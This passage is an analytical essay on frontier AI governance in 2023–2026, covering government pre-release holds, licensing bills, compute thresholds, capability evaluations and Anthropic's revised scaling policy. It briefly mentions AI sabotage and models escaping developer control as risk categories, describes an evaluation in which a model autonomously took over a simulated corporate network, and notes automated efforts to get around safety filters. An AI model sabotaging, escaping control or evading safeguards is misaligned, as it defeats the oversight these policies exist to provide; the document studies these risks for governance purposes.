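OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for 26 June. It showed the model to the government beforehand, and officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. OpenAI agreed. Altman announced the change as "bad news", while the company described it as a "short-term step" while it worked out a repeatable process with the administration. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

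The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a licensing regime without any law behind it, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when everyone else may have it. The left-leaning think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could secretly use the same power to favour friends or to punish a company for what its models say. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had raised a similar fear about the June order, telling The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was one such company, already in court over the Defense Department's decision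 to label it a supply-chain risk.

The other reading is that officials faced an unusual threat and used the tools they had. Mayer Brown considers it possible that the Commerce Department wanted to address the offensive abilities of these particular models, not claim power over AI models in general. A specific report had prompted the letter, and the department withdrew the requirement once Anthropic had built a new filter and made its commitments. The June order's disclaimer applied only to the voluntary framework and did not limit existing export powers, although the Center for American Progress also calls the letter a stark contradiction of the order.

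The think tank's argument is weak where it describes the export controls as an implicit threat to companies that don't take part in the voluntary programme. Anthropic wasn't punished for staying out. It had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks, as HSF Kramer reports, and officials had not finished designing the framework on 12 June. The lesson for other developers is probably more worrying, because cooperation had not protected Anthropic.

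GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the claim. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, and the request came before the model's public release. This makes it harder to explain the events of June as either a grudge against Anthropic or a response to one faulty filter. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose its newest product in an afternoon. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation might be close to compulsory in practice, given the risk of national security scrutiny.

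"De facto licensing" is a fair description of those few weeks. Two leading developers waited for officials to agree before releasing a model to the public, and one of them had to accept conditions. It is less clear that a lasting system exists. Neither company refused a request, so nobody knows how far the government would have gone to enforce one. The process also lacked most of what advocates of licensing had proposed in 2023. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no application to file in advance, and officials had no deadline for answering. The kind of licensing authority that Anderljung and colleagues described would have examined Fable's filters before 9 June.

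### Since August

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the charge of licensing. The secrecy is well documented, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported it separately in September.

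Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because a published benchmark of cyberattack skills could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But that argument doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, and a developer that doesn't know the procedure can't tell whether officials have treated it like its competitors.

Congress has meanwhile produced several proposals for stopping a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Most of the other proposals reverse the default of a licence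 by letting a developer release its model unless somebody intervenes.

| Rule or proposal | If officials do nothing | Who can stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Release licence, as proposed in 2023 | The model stays unreleased | The licensing authority, if the developer fails to show that it meets the standards |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer may release | Nobody, under the order itself |
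| American AI Security Act | The developer may release once the review period ends | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally carry out first |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer may release | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer may release | The Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
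| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer may release | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a licence among the bills in the table that reverse the default. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with the option of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

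That exception addresses an old objection to licensing, that slow or understaffed officials could hold up a model indefinitely. But if several companies submitted models in the same month and the NSA had too few testers, the least examined model might be released by default. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, so the bill would depend heavily on how many specialists the NSA can hire.

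The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its emergency orders could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so the government could act against a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted. But the Commerce Secretary would have to recognise the danger in time and show that it was imminent. Under a licensing system, a developer that can't explain how its model behaves doesn't get permission, but under an emergency power that ignorance helps the developer because officials have nothing to base an order on.

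Anthropic's draft puts an even heavier burden on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says a court could issue an order only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and only through the court. This would rule out a letter like the one of 12 June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, though court review would also protect other developers from an official with a grudge.

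None of these bills had become law by early December. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in the next Congress, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. His administration has continued to rely on voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, but they did not agree to hold back a model until an auditor or an official approved it.

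## How did compute thresholds enter the law?

Any licence, reporting duty or ban needs a way to determine which models it covers, preferably before they are trained. In 2023 the White House and the European Union both chose training compute as the criterion.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it. A company planning a run that will cost millions of dollars has to work out how many processors it needs and for how long, whereas it can't test the model until it exists. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure, since a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rented without seeing the customer's code or data. Training cost also rises with compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting processors would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶,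 on an optimistic assumption about rental rates. Most university laboratories and start-ups would stay below both thresholds.

Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to danger. The argument that it is rests on scaling laws. Researchers have observed that past models made fewer errors in predicting their data when they were trained with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and some of those abilities are dangerous.

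### Counting the operations

For a large language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

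A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10²⁵, but about a third of the 10²⁶ in the American order. The developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

An inspector can check the total against the hardware. An Nvidia A100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a plausible rate for a large run, performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a week. The developer would need about 40,000 of these chips for twelve weeks, and they would be hard to hide from the building's owner or the electricity supplier.

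Regulators must still decide what to count when they apply the formula. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, they should count only the active ones. They must also decide what belongs to training. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that such loose definitions encourage developers to choose whichever method keeps them below the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter while the compute in the largest runs grows fourfold every year. That is true for a model ten times over the threshold, but when a model is only 5% under it, the counting method determines whether the model is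 covered.

### Reporting, presumption and prohibition

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had planned or begun. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order didn't require companies to do red-teaming, though Heim and Koessler thought that a company with nothing to share would look irresponsible. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

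Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Exceeding the threshold doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its number of users.

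A cap on training is much more severe. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper that Miotti and Akash Wasil first wrote for the British AI summit of November 2023, proposes a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The only exception would be an international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium or MAGIC, which would do the research that companies no longer could. Developers would also have to prove that any system above a second, lower limit, the "danger threshold", was safe enough. The model in the example above would need 36 times as many operations as the cap allows. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 8.4 × 10²³ operations, just under the cap.

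Other campaigners and researchers have proposed thresholds for international agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several of these proposals, including those by Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and his colleagues, and PauseAI. Comparing them with the two official rules shows that the size of a threshold is a poor guide to how strict the rule is.

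| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Bilge's draft treaty | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | The developer comes under international oversight |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti | Nobody outside MAGIC may train the model |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider takes on extra duties |
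| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | Test results decide whether development may continue |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's draft treaty | Nobody may develop the model |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110 | The developer reports to the government |

The Sanders–Casar bill, which would make developers seek approval, also has a trigger at 10²⁵. A country that has "adopted a compute threshold" could therefore have imposed anything from a paperwork requirement to a ban.

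The stricter proposals also tend to set lower compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler instead recommend higher thresholds for stricter requirements, because a crude measure will catch some harmless models and that mistake does more harm when the rule is a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects compute caps altogether, arguing that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

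Supporters of a cap answer that the better measures come too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a compute threshold that would trigger a pause, argues that tests for dangerous abilities can't reveal failures nobody has thought of. If so, it makes sense to set the limit below the dangerous level of compute, but the argument doesn't establish how far below. Miotti chose 10²⁴ because GPT-4 already did well in professional exams, because several experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and because most useful AI needs far less compute. Developers have since gone far beyond 10²⁴ without causing a catastrophe, so the cap would have stopped much work that turned out to be tolerable. Miotti could reply that a limit is only useful if it comes before the disaster, and the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute that.

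### Where the official figures came from

Hooker pointed out that none of the policies that used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ justified that figure over a larger or smaller one. The best clue to the choice is which models each threshold covered at the time. The American threshold of 10²⁶, which no known model had crossed by mid-2024, was just high enough to exclude existing models but cover the next generation. The European threshold of 10²⁵ already covered some of the most advanced models. According to Heim and Koessler, one developer, Inflection, had officially reported a model above 10²⁵, and outsiders estimated that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra had crossed it too.

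A threshold above the frontier suits a government that thinks existing models are safe enough but wants warning of the next ones, while a threshold at the frontier suits one that already wants companies to check what they are selling. Heim and Koessler also interpret the AI Act as targeting models relative to the current frontier, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, and the rules would eventually stop covering models like GPT-4. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without putting a new law through the European Parliament.

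The American rule lasted less than fifteen months. When Trump revoked it in January 2025, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation on regular reporting but had not finalized it. In February, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the proposal might stall for good. The rule was easy for a new president to remove because it rested on an executive order. The European threshold is part of a statute, and its duties have applied since August 2025.

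The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use after the order ended. The Biden administration also used it in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, and state legislators adopted it. An early scholarly draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI". Legislators copy such figures partly for convenience, since a company that already counts its training operations for one government can give the same total to another. This is a reason to use a common number, but it doesn't show that the number is right.

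### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Hooker's main objection is that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She cites small models that outperform far larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B. Better data and training methods can make up for smaller size, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Models far below either official threshold cause some known harms, such as producing toxic text and leaking private data.

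The gap between Llama-3 8B and Falcon is smaller when measured in operations instead of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, so the better model had less than a twentieth of the parameters but used nearly a fifth of the compute. Hooker's point still holds, because a fivefold saving within a year is large enough to upset a fixed threshold. But both models fall below 10²⁵ operations, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the most dangerous models will be among those with the most compute.

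Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They say compute correlates with prediction error, error with abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is only a "very crude" proxy for risk. They still consider it good enough for the use they recommend, as a first filter that only has to pick out a few models for closer inspection. They compare the threshold to the EU's rule that an online platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks, a cutoff that also doesn't mark the exact point where danger begins.

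Casper and colleagues make the defence more general by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which limit how it goes about it. Uncertainty about a technology can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. If a registration threshold is badly placed, some company fills in unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for Executive Order 14110 but not for Miotti's cap. The AI Act falls in between, because a provider wrongly caught by it has to pay for evaluations and security as well as paperwork.

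So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker criticizes using a threshold to sort models into risky and safe, while Heim and Koessler defend using one to decide which models to inspect now and which to leave for later. Their real disagreement is about the models that the threshold misses. A dangerous model just below it gets no inspection, and an understaffed regulator may come to treat everything below it as safe. Hooker also complains that governments with few technical specialists were preparing for hypothetical future models while existing ones caused harm. She was then head of the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*. Her employer therefore had a stake in such rules, though her technical claims don't depend on that.

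The third position became the most influential in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and commissioned a group of academics to advise him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group produced, advised that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone" and work best, if at all, as a first screen that is easy to apply. The group had received more than 60 comments on its draft. Those on compute thresholds ranged from calling the thresholds necessary to asking for a stronger dismissal, but all acknowledged that they had significant flaws.

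Later that year, Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, listed the same three camps, which would use compute, avoid it, or combine it with a measure more closely tied to risk. He concluded that scientists had reached no consensus. As a lead writer of the California report, he belonged to the third camp. In practice, the first and third camps are hard to tell apart, since Heim and Koessler also want other measures to follow the initial compute filter.

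### Better algorithms and longer answers

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated. Suppose better methods halve every year the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the European threshold. This is an argument for lowering the threshold over time.

Cheaper hardware is an argument for raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so smaller companies can gradually afford training runs that only the largest once could. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. In mid-2024, perhaps a handful of models exceeded 10²⁵ and none exceeded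 10²⁶. Even the present number is hard to establish, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of models whose developers don't publish it. But if the forecast is roughly right, a threshold meant to cover a few exceptional models will soon cover most of the industry's large ones.

A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss more of the dangerous models while also catching more of the harmless ones. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

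Developers can also get more capability from the same amount of training compute. One way is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces examples to train a smaller "student" model. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a student nearly as capable as its teacher might fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. The firm doubts that developers could safely rely on this to avoid the AI Act's rules, since the Act also lets regulators judge a model's capabilities by benchmarks and other technical tools.

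The most serious difficulty is inference, the computation done when a model is used. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model spends about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations on an answer of 1,000 tokens. A user can also let it reason for 100,000 tokens, repeat this a hundred times and keep the best result. This takes 10,000 times as much computation and may solve problems that the short answer would get wrong, but the model's training total remains 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that users could thereby make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it.

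However, the same paper notes that the gains from extra inference compute level off unless researchers find new ways to use it, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount would probably waste most of it. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. But by the estimates they cite, such improvements are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and the European and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

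Counting inference compute as well would be awkward because the total would depend on how people use a model. The same weights could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for the main training run and adding a second, smaller one for other systems. That might catch the obvious cases, but regulators would have another threshold to keep up to date.

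Proposals for revising the thresholds differ mostly in speed. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have governments review the figure at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler have suggested that regulators might need to do so every couple of months. Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would give up the main advantage of compute, because a developer couldn't be sure before training, or even at release, whether its model would be covered.

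### Revenue, users and capabilities

Legislators have mostly kept compute and added a second test. The California report sorts the possible tests into four groups by what they measure: the developer (such as its staff or revenue), the cost of the model (including compute), the model's results in evaluations, and its effect on the world (such as the number of users). It recommends choosing the test that fits the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare small companies can use revenue, and one worried about cyberattacks can test models for hacking ability.

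The families also differ in when they can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training and evaluate the model afterwards, but it can count users only after release. A rule about security during training can't depend on a number that isn't known until a year later. For this reason, compute remains the first test even in laws whose drafters distrusted it.

The EU combined several kinds of criteria from the start. Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the Commission consider benchmarks, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. California's 2025 law combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue test for its heavier duties. In June 2026 the White House used capability instead, relying on a classified cyberattack benchmark in Executive Order 14409.

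A revenue test partly conflicts with the advice Newsom received. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic tests of company size, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Combining the revenue test with a compute threshold excludes the experimenting company, since it won't reach 10²⁶ operations. The combined test still misses the small developer, and legislators seem to have accepted this to answer the charge that they were burdening start-ups.

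### Cloud providers and chips

Thresholds for models are part of a wider programme called compute governance, which uses the supply of computing power to monitor and sometimes control who trains which models. Chips suit this purpose because few companies make or operate them in quantity. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on large computing clusters, regardless of how they were used. The threshold was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At that speed, a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold for models, in a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

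Cloud providers could report as well. Under "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, a data centre would verify who rents its machines. SB 1047 contained such a rule, and the Commerce Department proposed another. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that drafters again used compute thresholds to spare ordinary customers. SB 1047's rule would have applied only to customers renting enough capacity to train a model the bill covered. A developer could try to avoid the check by splitting a training run across several providers and staying below the threshold at each. The providers would have to compare records to notice.

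A treaty would need stronger checks, since a government that suspects a rival of secret training won't trust the rival's own cloud companies. Miotti suggests borrowing from the monitoring of nuclear programmes and, later, building the monitoring into the hardware. In one such design, published by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in 2023, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on advanced chips.

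Such devices would make a training total harder to falsify, but they would not fix the weaknesses of the total itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of these mechanisms, lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so an inspector looking for large runs could miss it even if it had given an existing model a dangerous new skill.

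## How did testing models become a policy?

Regulators can't determine what a model is able to do from the total compute used to train it, so somebody has to test the model. Evaluation was easy to adopt because governments could start testing without passing a law, developers were already testing their own models, and nobody had to decide in advance what would happen if a test went badly. Without that decision, a bad result didn't oblige anyone to act.

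### From threat model to score

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with an AI model and how. Testers then choose tasks that this person would need the model to perform, and score the model on them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the developer has to act.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took all but the last of these steps in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The threat was an attacker with access to a company's network who directs a model to take over the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. One is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded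 at them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

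The average is useful because it shows progress even among models that never finish. The number of complete takeovers is closer to what a defender wants to know, but ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. A model with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times in ten.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

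AISI published the scores along with advice to organisations, such as installing security updates and keeping logs. It didn't name a score at which Anthropic would have to change or withhold the model. Frontier safety frameworks are developers' own attempt to specify when test results require such action.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. The basic commitment is that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

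Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for such a model include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and first activated them in May 2025.

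This structure lets people who disagree about what AI will be able to do agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a terrorist can accept the commitment without expecting to have to act on it, while someone who expects it within a year gets a promise of safeguards. But both must trust the test used to decide whether the condition has been met.

Thresholds are usually written in words, so somebody has to judge whether a test score amounts to "significant" help. The score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's best performance. In 2024, after a year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the resulting risk low.

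A framework can also leave out a danger that testers are already measuring. The four thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Williams and Freund note that the company had removed earlier references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. When AISI reported its results two months later, the policy had no cyberattack threshold to compare them with.

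### The pledge to pause

In March 2023, Anthropic announced that it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate those models. *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the announcement. Six months later, the first version of the policy turned the plan into if-then commitments. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

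From the start, the pledge allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but that many people thought the pledge was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

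One threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept a more distant one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had promised to show how it had reduced the risks of any model that crossed the old threshold. Now it only recommends that the whole industry make a similar case for models that cross the new one.

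| Version | Date | What Anthropic promised if its safeguards fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | To pause, unless a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
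| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, with a statement that it remains free to pause at any time |

Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on the tests when it announced version 3.0. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

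Some of the safeguards were also more than a single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The policy itself gives a more general argument. If one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on leading models. This is a real problem, but every developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument. The argument also depends on Anthropic's safety work outweighing the pressure that its progress puts on those competitors.

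Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that it had still broken promises others had relied on, and so made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He described the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because a pause would have been a credible warning that the risks were serious. They became more positive on closer reading, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

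They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly done so with its draft federal bill.

### What replaced the pledge

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay if necessary to match them. The promise therefore applies when waiting would put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, but not in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably the more dangerous case.

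Anthropic now publishes more information in place of the old pledge. Every three to six months it releases a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company went ahead with them. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how this grading works. One goal was to find ways around the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. To Anthropic's credit, the goal was specific enough that the company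 could have failed to meet it. But Anthropic also chose the goal and judged in its own report whether it had succeeded.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April 2026, version 3.2 also gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Legal experts told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that the founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over holding back a model for more tests. Since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November, delaying a release may also lower the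 share price.

### What government testers can do

AISI got early access to Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and could compare the model with others because the institute had been testing cyber skills since 2023. No British law requires developers to submit models for testing before release, so the institute depends on their cooperation and has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products it may have to criticise.

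The Mythos article shows that such an institute can publish detailed results as well as an overall judgment. AISI gave success rates, compared named models from competing companies, and explained where its tests were unrealistic. Still, both sides may want to keep some results private because detailed findings could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

Anthropic's terms for private reviewers of its Risk Reports are more explicit. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish criticism of the report and of the company's conduct, but not confidential information such as a model's design. Neither the reviewers nor their managers can have a financial interest in Anthropic.

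Neither AISI nor these reviewers can block a release. In the United States, testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't amount to approval. When American officials held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, they used an export rule in one case and a request in the other. The testers don't have such powers themselves, though their results may persuade officials to use them.

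### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outsiders with "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators, and he proposed that Congress require them.

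Someone inside the company should be able to see problems that a tester of finished models would miss, such as the start of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But working beside the company's staff every day may lead that person to share their view of what is acceptable.

American bank supervisors face a similar risk when they station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for agencies that can punish a bank, while the evaluators at Anthropic are there because the company invited them. The commitment has more force than a private intention because journalists and employees can notice if Anthropic abandons it, but no law prevents the company from doing so.

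### The White House accord

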